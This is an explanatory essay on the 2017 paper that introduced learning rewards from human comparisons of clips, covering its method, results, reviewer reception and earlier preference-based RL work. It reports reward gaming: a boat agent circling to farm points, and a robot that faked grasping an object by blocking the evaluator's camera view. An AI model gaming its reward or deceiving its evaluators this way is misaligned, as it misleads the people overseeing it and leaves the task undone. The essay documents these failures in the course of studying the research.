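# How the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" was received, and whether its importance was visible then

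## What the 2017 paper did and found

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* is a paper by Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. They posted it online in June 2017 and presented it that December at NIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. They trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games without giving them a score to aim for. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, and a neural network learned from those choices what to reward.

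Researchers now usually name the paper as the origin of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard form of RLHF today. Developers start with a language model (a network that predicts text) and collect people's judgments of which of two answers is better. They then train a second model to predict those judgments, and train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Paid workers still supply such judgments for the newest systems, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models lists "preference selection" first among their tasks.

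### Reward functions and the boat that went in circles

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as it can. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the screen of a game or the joint angles of a robot, and uses its policy to choose an action. This repeats for millions of steps. A reward function, normally a few lines of code written by a programmer, assigns a number to each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high totals become more likely. In an Atari game, the reward usually comes from the game's score.

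This kind of training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the number, including behaviour the programmer never considered. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for completing the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

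The learning algorithm had worked as designed. DeepMind (2020) later attributed the fault to the points for the targets. Such intermediate rewards can help an agent reach a goal, but they can also change which behaviour is optimal, and here they made circling earn more reward than racing.

Someone could presumably have repaired the boat's reward by hand. Christiano and colleagues had harder cases in mind, such as a robot that scrambles an egg or cleans a table, where a programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings. A person could demonstrate some tasks for the system to copy, but couldn't demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and no resemblance to a human one. Having a person give the rewards directly was impractical, because RL systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and someone would have to watch all of it. The time spent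 watching had to fall by several orders of magnitude. In its post about the boat, OpenAI had already suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped it from circling.

### The method, step by step

The solution was to replace the written reward function with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which behaviour people prefer. Earlier researchers had tried this on much simpler problems. The person judges a few hundred or a few thousand pairs of clips, and the reward model then scores every step of the agent's practice.

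The policy acted at random at first. As it played the game or moved the robot, the software cut recordings of its behavior into clips and sent them in pairs to a contractor. The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games. The contractor pressed an arrow key to choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", which took three to five seconds per pair on average. The software counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded every "can't tell". It fitted the reward model to the accumulated choices, and an ordinary RL algorithm trained the policy to maximize the predicted reward.

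These three processes (acting, judging, fitting) ran at the same time, each feeding the next. As the policy improved, it reached situations that no earlier clip had shown, so the contractors had to keep judging new clips. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the agents sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. They asked for comparisons less often as training went on, roughly halving the rate each time the length of training doubled. The new comparisons kept changing the reward while the policy trained on it, so they chose algorithms that tolerate such changes: trust region policy optimization for the robots and advantage actor-critic for the games.

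The contractors needed no technical knowledge, but they did need to know the goal. Under the instructions in the appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they had to select the clip "in which better things happen", with "better" defined for each task. For the robot Hopper, the first priority was for its centre to move to the right, and its height broke ties. Before judging clips of an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes. Somebody still had to put the goal into words, but the contractors could apply those words with common sense, and nobody had to turn them into code.

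### How choices become a reward

The remaining step is to get from "the left clip is better" to a number for each moment of behaviour. Write R₁ for the sum of the rewards that the model predicts over all the steps of clip 1, and R₂ for the same sum over clip 2. The model's predicted probability that a person will prefer clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players: there the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other, and here the gap between two summed rewards gives the chance that a person picks one clip over the other.

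Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) is about 7.4, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 73%. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same answer because only the difference matters. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale, and the software rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

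People sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, but the formula's prediction approaches 100% as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In the example, this changes the prediction to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%. It also keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, which limits how much one careless answer on an easy pair can distort the reward model.

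To fit the model, the software minimises a cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities match what happened:

loss = −Σ [ μ(1) · log P(1 over 2) + μ(2) · log P(2 over 1) ]

The sum runs over all stored comparisons. If the person chose clip 1, μ(1) is 1 and μ(2) is 0; after a tie, both are one half. The plain 73% prediction adds 0.31 to the loss when it is right (the person chooses clip 1) and 1.31, about four times as much, when it is wrong. Reducing the total raises the predicted reward of whatever tends to appear in winning clips and lowers it for whatever tends to appear in losing ones. The person never marks which moment in a clip was good or bad, so the model has to learn that from patterns across many comparisons.

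In practice, the software used an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The agent's reward was the average of their normalised predictions. The ensemble also helped choose which pairs to show the contractor. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the winner of every pair, and sent the contractor those on which the predictions varied most. Disagreement was meant to show where a human answer would teach the models most. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse on some tasks.

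They had better evidence for two other choices, asking for comparisons instead of scores and showing clips instead of single frames. People found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons also did much better than one trained on numerical totals, though on Atari neither was consistently better. With single frames, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get equally good results on the robot tasks.

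### Robots and Atari games with the score hidden

To see whether this method worked, Christiano and colleagues took standard test problems that already had a reward function, hid it from the agent and used it only to grade the result. Atari games display the score on the screen, so the researchers blacked out that area. Many robot simulations restart when the robot falls over, from which the agent could learn that falling is bad, so they removed those restarts too.

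"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared three kinds of training. The first used people's choices between clips. The second used synthetic labels, meaning a program always picked the clip with the higher true reward. The third was ordinary RL with full access to the true reward. The first two methods would count as successful if they performed nearly as well as the third.

The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and ranged from balancing a pendulum to making two-legged and four-legged bodies run. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary RL on all of them, although training was less stable. Human comparisons were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones, except on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. Contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright,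 and this helped more than the similar bonus in the hand-written reward.

With 1,400 synthetic labels, the method did slightly better than ordinary RL with the true reward. This surprised Christiano and colleagues, because the labels contain no information beyond that reward. They attributed the result to the reward model also giving credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, which makes learning easier. In the conference version, they added a more mundane possibility, that the gain might come from small changes in the scale of the rewards or from the bonus they used to encourage exploration.

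The results with human feedback rest on little data. Each curve shows a single run, while the robot curves with synthetic feedback average five. For two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. The eight runs mostly went well, which is decent evidence that people can train such agents, but they don't show how reliably a second contractor would have got the same result.

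The Atari games were harder because the agent had to learn from raw images, and the number of human comparisons rose to 5,500 per game. Results varied a good deal across the seven games.

| Game | Result against ordinary RL on the true score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close with 3,300 synthetic labels |
| Seaquest | Came near with synthetic labels, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Came near with synthetic labels; with human labels the agent never beat the first level |
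| Space Invaders | Never matched, though the agent often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Never matched; reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Did better with human labels |

On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The preprint of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* attributes the shortfall to possible labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and their uneven pace. Qbert may have posed an additional problem because clips of under two seconds from that game can be confusing to watch.

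In Enduro the player drives a car past other cars. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes, so it rarely gets a reward. Contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier. The agent trained on their feedback beat the baseline RL algorithm and did about as well as DQN, another well-known algorithm.

The team's DeepMind members gave the public a starker summary. In *Learning through human feedback* (2017), Leike, Martic and Legg called the Enduro results superhuman and wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout. This is a harsher description of the Breakout results than the paper's, which reports substantial improvement with synthetic labels.

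The experiments established fairly firmly that the human effort was affordable. An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps. Each comparison showed the contractor two clips of 25 steps, so 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the agent's experience. A footnote in the preprint of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* puts the cost of computing for a day's training at about $25, and the cost of five hours of labour at the US minimum wage at about $36. Because these costs were so close, the authors argued, further savings in human time would bring diminishing returns.

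### The backflip and the false grasp

The method was meant to teach tasks for which no score exists, though hiding a known score is a good way to test it. In the main demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 human comparisons. The comparisons took less than an hour of human time in total, or under four seconds each. Meanwhile, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's blog post on the paper, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), though the simulation ran much faster than real time.

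For comparison, the OpenAI team spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. The core of their published code is one line that multiplies a measure of backward roll by a factor that grows with the robot's height and two smaller terms. It worked, but OpenAI described the resulting flip as "a lot less elegant". This is slightly at odds with what Christiano and colleagues wrote in the preprint, that it was unclear how to hand-engineer a reward for such behaviours. In the conference version they called them "hard-to-specify", which is more consistent with a reward function that took two hours to write.

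The comparison of one hour with two also has limits. For the backflip, the researchers judged elegance by eye and gave the feedback themselves, whereas most of the earlier tests had used contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The demonstration is striking, and the difference is visible when the two animations are viewed side by side, but it involved only one robot, and nobody measured how the two approaches compare in general.

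Two more behaviours got less attention. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg, again in under an hour. An Enduro agent learned from roughly 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars, even though the game rewards passing them, but changes in the background scenery confused it. The Enduro result is relevant to the boat in the lagoon because the agent followed human choices that conflicted with the game's score.

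Human choices can mislead an agent too. OpenAI acknowledged that the algorithm does only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct, and gave the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the object and the evaluator's camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object, and the evaluator approved. As with the boat, the robot scored well without doing the task, but this time it was because the evaluator could see the scene from only one angle. The team dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

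## The case that the paper was a small extension of earlier work

Little in the paper's method was new in 2017. Researchers had trained agents on rankings of their behaviour since 2011, the formula for turning choices into rewards dated from 1952, and the two RL algorithms it used came from papers published in 2015 and 2016. Two of the three anonymous reviewers who read Christiano and colleagues' paper for NIPS thought it added little to earlier work, and there is a good deal of support for that view in the earlier papers.

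### The three reviews

Reviewer 2 made this case in three sentences, writing that Christiano and colleagues had applied existing systems for learning from human preferences to problems of much higher dimension, and that this was "a trivially extension without any major difficulties". The reviewer didn't identify the earlier systems or explain why the step would be easy.

Reviewer 3 argued the point more carefully, finding the paper interesting, clear and technically sound but "rather incremental" compared with earlier preference-based RL, which learns from rankings and comparisons. The reviewer's example was a 2016 paper by Wirth, apparently *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann). Christiano's team had acknowledged that their main contribution was scale. If that meant only using a neural network for the policy and moving to MuJoCo and Atari, the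 reviewer was "less enthusiastic". This description omits the neural network that replaced the reward function, which was the bigger departure because some earlier systems already had neural-network policies.

Reviewer 3 also distrusted the finding that agents trained on synthetic labels sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward. Those labels were generated from the true reward alone, so the reviewer expected agents trained on them to do strictly worse. The reviewer called the result "highly unexpected" and was not satisfied by the explanation that the learned reward was smoother. The doubt was fair, because no experiment in the paper tested that explanation. But the main claim required only that agents do nearly as well without the true reward, which would hold even if the better scores were an accident of reward scaling.

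Reviewer 1 recommended acceptance, writing that the paper had little theory and no guarantees but addressed an important problem with well-conducted experiments. The reviewer expected it to "get a lot of attention from the community". To explain the surprising results, the reviewer suggested that people may judge a clip by how promising the situation looks as well as by what the agent achieves in it, so their choices would carry hints about the future that the true reward lacks. That could explain cases like Enduro, where human labels did better than the score, but not the results from synthetic labels, which followed the true reward exactly.

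NIPS accepted the paper as a poster, without a talk. NIPS (2017) listed Christiano, Brown and Amodei only under "Poster Wed #1" in the conference book, while authors who also gave a talk had a further entry marked "Oral" or "Spotlight". The poster was one of more than two hundred in the Pacific Ballroom on the evening of Wednesday 6 December. The organisers evidently did not single the paper out. At least one early sign supported Reviewer 1's forecast, as Jessica Yung gave a seminar on the work of Christiano and colleagues at Cambridge University's engineering department three weeks before the conference.

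### What researchers had built before 2017

People had been rewarding agents by hand for years before the 2017 paper. In TAMER, a system that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented in 2009, a person watches an agent and gives it feedback as it acts. The software learns to predict that feedback for each combination of situation and action, spreading each signal over the agent's last few actions because people react with a delay. TAMER therefore already learned a substitute for the reward function, though Knox and Stone used it on tasks that an agent can master quickly.

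Learning from preferences instead of scores began in 2011 with two groups working independently, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). One of them, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), wrote software for *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* that ranked the possible actions in a given situation by trying each one, letting the current policy play on to the end, and comparing the outcomes. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) turned this into a general framework in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* because numerical rewards are often unavailable or arbitrary. In medicine, for example, a conventional RL system needs a number for a patient's death, and it is hard to tell how the choice of number will affect the treatment the system learns.

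The other group, at Université Paris-Sud, had robot swarms in mind. The designer of a swarm knows what the swarm as a whole should do but cannot write a reward for the individual robot or demonstrate its part. Christiano's team later gave much the same reason for their own work. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) describes a method in which the robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, the software updates its estimate of what the expert likes, and the robot uses that estimate to build a new policy. The cycle repeats until the behaviour is satisfactory. Akrour and colleagues tested the method on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots.

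The same three researchers then tried to reduce the number of rankings. Their second system, which Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) describe in *APRIL*, is one of the two closest ancestors of the 2017 method, so its workings matter for the question of novelty. As the robot moves, the software sorts its sensor and motor readings into clusters of similar situations. It describes a whole run by a list u of the fractions of time that the robot spent in each cluster, and gives the run a score

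J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_D u_D

where D is the number of clusters. The weights w are what the software learns. It looks for the smallest weights that make each preferred run outscore the run it beat by at least 1, with a penalty wherever that is impossible. Suppose there are only two clusters, and the expert prefers a run with time fractions (0.2, 0.8) to one with (0.7, 0.3). The smallest weights that satisfy the condition are −1 and 1. They give the preferred run a score of 0.6 and the other −0.4, a gap of exactly 1.

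This score is an average of rewards per step. Each cluster has its own reward, which the robot collects for every step it spends there. The 2017 method also scores a clip by adding up rewards per step, but it computes each reward from the observation with a neural network, whereas APRIL looks it up in a short list. APRIL fits the rewards by requiring a minimum gap between the two scores, and the 2017 method does so by turning the scores into a probability that one clip is preferred, but both raise the score of the preferred behavior and lower the score of the other. On this reading, Reviewer 2 had a strong case, because replacing APRIL's list with a network and its policy search with a modern RL algorithm gives most of the 2017 method.

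APRIL chose what to show the expert in a more sophisticated way. Many sets of weights fit a handful of rankings, so APRIL took each set that remained possible, calculated the value of the candidate run or the best run so far, whichever was better, and averaged the results. A candidate scored well if the expert might like it a great deal under some plausible reading of the rankings. Akrour and colleagues could only approximate the average, but the method aimed to use the expert's effort to find a good policy, not to learn the expert's taste in full.

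They tested APRIL on two small simulations. In one, a car had to reach the top of a hill. In the other, a policy chose a cancer patient's drug dose each month for a year, given the size of the tumour and the toxicity of the treatment. Both policies were small neural networks with two inputs and one output, and the larger had 397 adjustable weights. On average over 101 runs, about 15 rankings were enough to match a rival method that started with an expert's demonstration. That is impressively few, but the rankings came from a program rather than a person, and it used a fixed rule, such as which car reached the top sooner.

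Experiments with human judges followed soon afterwards. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2013) had an expert state preferences among the behaviours of a physical e-puck, a small wheeled robot. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, in a similar way and added a model of the user's mistakes. In this model, the user always picks the better behaviour if the true difference between the two scores, z, is larger than a threshold, δ. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct choice is (δ + z) / (2δ), which falls to one half as z approaches zero. Because δ is unknown, the software averages over a range of values. Christiano's team used a cruder model, which assumed a constant 10% error rate.

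The other close ancestor, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), also appeared at NIPS, five years earlier. Wilson and colleagues showed an expert short runs of two policies that started from the same state, and asked which run was better. They assumed that the expert preferred whichever run came closer to an ideal policy the expert had in mind. Each answer shifted the estimate of that ideal policy, and the software chose questions that would shift it quickly. It then acted on the most probable estimate, without using RL. The method learned effective policies on the paper's four benchmark problems, again from simulated answers.

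*Programming by Feedback*, by Akrour and colleagues, describes opposite weaknesses in the two 2012 systems. APRIL used long demonstrations, which tire the expert and make errors more likely. Wilson's team used short ones, which are easier to judge, but they had to know in advance which starting states were worth showing. APRIL's inventors had also noticed that an expert may like or dislike a run because of a fragment of it, and they proposed learning from fragments as future work. So by 2014 the literature contained both the case for short clips and the main obstacle to using them.

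Another obstacle was that many methods needed a model of how the robot or its surroundings respond to each action, and such a model is often unavailable and hard to learn. Wirth and colleagues aimed to work without one in the 2016 paper that Reviewer 3 apparently had in mind. Anyone who wanted to apply preference-based RL to a complicated simulator would have had to do the same.

### What the 2017 paper changed

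Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as the Paris group's papers of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson's. The table compares their system with the two from 2012.

| | Akrour and colleagues (2012) | Wilson and colleagues (2012) | Christiano and colleagues (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system learned | One weight for each cluster of sensor readings | An ideal policy, built on hand-coded features | A neural network that rewards each step |
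| What the judge compared | Whole runs | Short runs from the same state | Clips of one to two seconds from different states |
| Who judged | A program | A program | Mostly contractors, with a program for comparison |
| Hardest tasks | Hill-climbing car, drug dosing | Four benchmark problems | Robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, Atari screens |

A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a body can move, such as a joint that bends. The 2017 team counted four in the Paris group's continuous tasks. The team included a pendulum-balancing task among its own eight robot tests specifically to represent the complexity of earlier work, and the other seven were meant to exceed it.

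"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" overstates one contrast with the Paris group's work by describing its rewards as depending on hand-coded features, meaning measurements a programmer has picked out as relevant. In the group's APRIL method, the features were clusters derived automatically from the robot's own data, and its inventors stressed that this required no knowledge of the task. The difference between the two methods is still large. A few clusters can summarise the position and speed of a car, but it is hard to see how they could have captured what matters on an Atari screen, where small changes in a few pixels decide whether the player scores.

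The short clips solved the problem that the 2014 paper had described. In a complicated simulator, nobody can place the robot in an arbitrary state, because most combinations of joint angles and speeds never occur in practice. The two clips in a pair therefore usually began in different states. This made the person's choice harder to interpret, because they might prefer a clip only because it started from a better position. Riad Akrour, the first author of the Paris papers, points out in the slides for a later talk (Akrour 2024, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*) that contractors were instructed to judge the actions in a clip and disregard the agent's situation.

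The team also worked out how long a clip should be. With very short clips, people spent most of their time understanding the scene. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers looked for the shortest length at which this happened, so that people spent little of their time getting oriented. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Paris group while using less than ten times as much human time. For APRIL, the estimate of human time can only be hypothetical, because a program did the ranking.

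### Was scaling a trivial step?

Christiano and colleagues directly addressed the objection that all this was familiar, writing that "our key contribution is to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning", which is reinforcement learning (RL) with large neural networks. They claimed to offer the first evidence that learning from preferences could work economically in the most advanced RL systems of the day. Whether this made the paper more than a small extension depends partly on how hard the scaling was.

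Some of the evidence in the paper supports Reviewer 2's view. Christiano's team ran the RL algorithms with settings that other researchers had already found to work, and adjusted only the bonus that keeps the robot policies exploring while the reward changes. Other researchers were also scaling up related methods. The team placed its work in "a recent trend" that included learning rewards from demonstrations and learning by imitation, both of which had moved to large neural networks in 2016. With so many groups making that move, someone would probably have done the same for learning from preferences before long.

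The tests in which the team removed parts of the method suggest that the paper was more than a small extension. When the team collected every comparison at the beginning, the agent behaved bizarrely, which they traced to a reward model that had captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. An engineer who had only added a neural reward model to a standard algorithm might have concluded from this that the idea didn't work.

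Even so, the remedy was not new. The Paris group's loop had always alternated between the robot's demonstrations and the expert's rankings, so the expert never judged only the robot's first attempts. But the search for the next policy began only after the robot had shown a run and the expert had ranked it, and such pauses become impractical when training takes tens of millions of steps. Christiano's team added a way to keep alternating without making the agent wait.

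The team also took many other small precautions. For Atari, they trained the reward model on an initial batch of comparisons before the policy began learning, because a policy that starts by optimising for an untrained model's errors may never recover. They held back about a third of the comparisons from each reward model to check that it was not simply memorising answers. None of this would count as a new algorithm, but precautions like these determine whether a known idea works on a hard problem. Reviewer 2 overlooks them with the phrase "without any major difficulties".

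Akrour's 2024 slides suggest that the 2017 method was in some respects a simplification of its predecessors. Akrour credits the paper as one of the first deep versions of preference-based RL and notes its large study with non-expert users, then lists the "main concessions" that made the scaling possible. The system picked pairs from what the agent had already done, whereas APRIL had designed new behaviours to learn from the expert's reaction. It also used disagreement among three reward models in place of a proper estimate of uncertainty, and choosing pairs this way may waste questions on behaviour that no one would want.

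Those concessions meant that the method needed far more feedback. Deep methods still needed more than 500 judgments in 2024, a number Akrour calls unrealistic and puts at orders of magnitude above what the older methods needed. He was planning to help individual farmers choose how to water and fertilise crops, and no farmer will sit through 500 comparisons. He adds that spreading the work over several contractors defeats the purpose if the aim is to learn one person's preferences. Christiano's team, however, was paying strangers by the hour to teach a task with an agreed goal, so a comparison that took a few seconds was cheap. Both groups had made progress, but the older researchers measured it by the number of judgments per task and the newer ones by the difficulty of the task.

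The reviewers asked what the algorithm contained that earlier algorithms did not, and Reviewers 2 and 3 were largely right about this. It was a reasonable question for a conference to ask, because in 2017 a researcher could put a neural network into almost any older method and submit the result, and reviewers needed some way to tell these papers apart.

But the criterion fits this paper badly, because the paper mainly answered an empirical question. Nobody could have deduced from the 2012 papers that a neural network fitted to 700 quick choices by contractors would be accurate enough to guide a robot through millions of steps of practice, or that the labour would cost about as much as the computing. Reviewer 3 found one of the results "highly unexpected", which contradicts the view that the experiments only confirmed what everyone knew. It is fair to call the method "incremental", but not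 "trivial", because the idea's simplicity did not make it certain to work.

Readers could also pass over the paper for reasons other than a lack of novelty. Jun Shern, who keeps reading notes online, wrote in January 2021 that the paper was "a big deal" but easy to underestimate. Shern had at first skipped it because relying on human feedback looked like a step backwards from systems that learn by themselves. That objection is more about taste than about whether the method was new, so a more original algorithm would not have answered it.

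### How later surveys divide the credit

Researchers who work on robots and games tend to credit others with the idea of learning from human preferences and Christiano's team with applying it to deep RL. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of standard tests for preference-based RL, describes the 2017 method as the framework that brought human preferences into deep RL.

Kaufmann and colleagues write more explicitly that RLHF "in its modern guise" has its origin in preference-based RL, as the two groups introduced it in 2011. They also observe that people often cite the 2017 paper as a seminal reference for RLHF, although Christiano's team placed the work within preference-based RL and the name RLHF came into use later. They consider the two terms hard to separate. Many researchers associate RLHF with reward models and deep RL, and preference-based RL with older methods that adjust a policy directly from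 preferences. Others, including Christiano's team, count reward models as part of preference-based RL.

The survey's solution is to make RLHF the wider category. Preference-based RL covers relative judgments, meaning comparisons and rankings of runs, states or actions. RLHF also covers numerical scores, corrections, advice about actions, and comments in ordinary language. The 2017 experiments fall inside both categories, because people in them only compared clips. The definition therefore gives no reason to start the history of RLHF in 2017. Kaufmann and colleagues kept that view in their 2025 version, whose abstract describes RLHF as building on preference-based RL.

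The survey gives part of the credit to earlier work by one of its own four authors, Eyke Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the 2011 paper on ranking actions and the 2012 framework. This gives him an interest in the question, but the survey's claim about dates is easy to check and is correct. The survey's choice of what to cover is more favourable to the 2017 paper. Kaufmann and colleagues concentrate on systems that learn a reward model from people during training, without requiring the person to be present all the time or the agent to wait for an answer. They consider this last property key to making the approach practical. The Paris group's earlier robots also learned from preferences, but they waited for the expert to answer.

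## The case that it was a step towards safe AI, as authors, press and alignment researchers put it in 2017

Both laboratories announced the paper as safety research, DeepMind on 12 June 2017 and OpenAI a day later. The safety case for the paper doesn't depend on its originality, which divided the NIPS reviewers. Christiano and colleagues, however, open the abstract by stressing usefulness, writing that people need to communicate complex goals to RL systems if those systems are to "interact usefully with real-world environments". The experiments fit both descriptions, because a machine that does what people want is both safer and more useful. Amodei saw this overlap as a strength, but some readers took it to mean that the work was ordinary machine learning.

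### What the laboratories claimed and conceded

OpenAI called techniques that remove the need to write a goal function "a step towards safe AI systems". It argued that people who write these functions often substitute something simple for what they really want, or get a complicated goal slightly wrong, and that either mistake can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behaviour. The boat that circled in the lagoon is an example of the first mistake. OpenAI described the research as typical of its safety team's work and invited interested readers to join.

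Leike and colleagues wrote DeepMind's post for a broader public. They began with AI's potential to help with climate change and healthcare, argued that it would do so only if people built it responsibly, and mentioned that DeepMind had its own technical safety team. Unlike OpenAI, they also argued that people can notice and correct bad behaviour because they keep comparing clips while the agent learns, and they called this "a crucial part of any safety system".

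People can only correct what they see, however. Leike and colleagues said a person has to review around 0.1% of the behaviour. For the backflip, the share was about 1%, since the 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips last 45 minutes and the robot had 70 hours of experience. That is plenty for a robot that tries the same movement thousands of times, but the person could easily miss a rare fault. If a robot did something harmful in one clip out of every 10,000, a person who watched 1,800 clips chosen at random would have about a one-in-six chance of seeing it. The actual method favours clips on which the reward models disagree, which might raise or lower those odds.

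Both laboratories reported failures in the same posts. OpenAI described the false grasp, and DeepMind described the endless rallies in Pong. Leike and colleagues traced the rallies to the reward model, which sometimes overestimates the reward in situations that nobody has judged. Learning the reward from people had removed the programmer's mistakes but introduced new ones, which came from the reward model in Pong and from the human evaluator in the grasping task.

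The posts also presented the human time needed for feedback as a bigger problem than the preprint did. The preprint predicted little benefit from reducing that time further, while Leike and colleagues wrote that a system needing several hundred to several thousand comparisons isn't yet ready for real-world problems. Both statements can be true if real tasks take longer to judge than a two-second clip of a video game, which seems likely. Leike and colleagues hoped that people would eventually give feedback in ordinary language, and expected a "step-change" from it.

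### Amodei on writing, tech support and conversation

Amodei was more specific about possible uses when he spoke to journalists. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (13 June), he named driving, organising events, writing and tech support, all tasks where success is hard to quantify. He added that the results so far covered only very simple environments.

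The Register, a British technology news site, pointed out that harder tasks such as cooking a meal or sending emails would need more feedback and could become expensive. Amodei agreed that future research might focus on reducing the supervision needed. He thought semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled examples together with many unlabelled ones, could help. He also suggested letting people say more with each answer. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so 900 choices provide at most 900 bits. Someone who could describe good behaviour in words, or point to the part of the screen that shows it, might communicate more in less time.

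Five weeks later, Amodei explained why such tasks are hard to program in an interview with Wiblin (2017), *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. In chess or Go, he said, the play is extremely complicated but a short script can tell who has won, so a system can practise over millions of games. Most things people do in real life, he said, have complicated goals. His examples were carrying on a conversation and being a good personal assistant, who schedules things and makes the employer's life easier without passing private information to the employer's boss.

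If a programmer wrote out such a goal in full, the description would be so long that it would almost certainly contain errors, while a short one could not capture what makes a dialogue good. Learning the goal from people's choices avoids both problems, at least in principle, because the system builds the description from examples and the person sees the consequences as it develops. In both interviews Amodei gave writing and conversation as examples of goals that are hard to program. The experiments he could point to were still Atari games and a backflip.

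Dario Amodei explained the link to safety most clearly in a conversation with Jeff Kaufman, who was looking into the risks of superintelligent AI and summarised it on his blog as *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei divided intelligence into predicting the environment, acting on the predictions, and having complex goals to pursue. He said researchers had put most of their effort into the first two, because many problems, such as recognising handwriting, have goals that are easy to state. He thought this imbalance was mainly an inconvenience in 2017, but could become dangerous if people built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across the board, while they were still new to specifying complex goals. He wanted researchers to work on goals early so that this work could keep up with the rest of the field. He thought the risk would be much higher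 if AGI came soon, perhaps because it took only extensions of existing methods and "a lot of scaling".

Kaufman asked why anyone needed altruistic reasons to do this work, given that companies also want their systems to do what people intend. Amodei answered that research on transparency and safety is difficult and pays off more in the long run than the short run, so companies will tend to underinvest in it. He added that there were far more promising directions than researchers, so a great deal depended on what researchers cared about. His answer is reasonable for safety research in general, but it fits this paper less well than most, because a method that lets companies train systems for tasks they could not previously specify has an obvious commercial use. Amodei himself mentioned that benefit to Wiblin.

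He told Kaufman that the result was only a step, and told Wiblin that it was "one little bit of progress" on one safety problem among several. The method still had to scale to harder tasks, and researchers still had to stop AI systems from tricking the people who judge them.

### Backflips and the robot apocalypse

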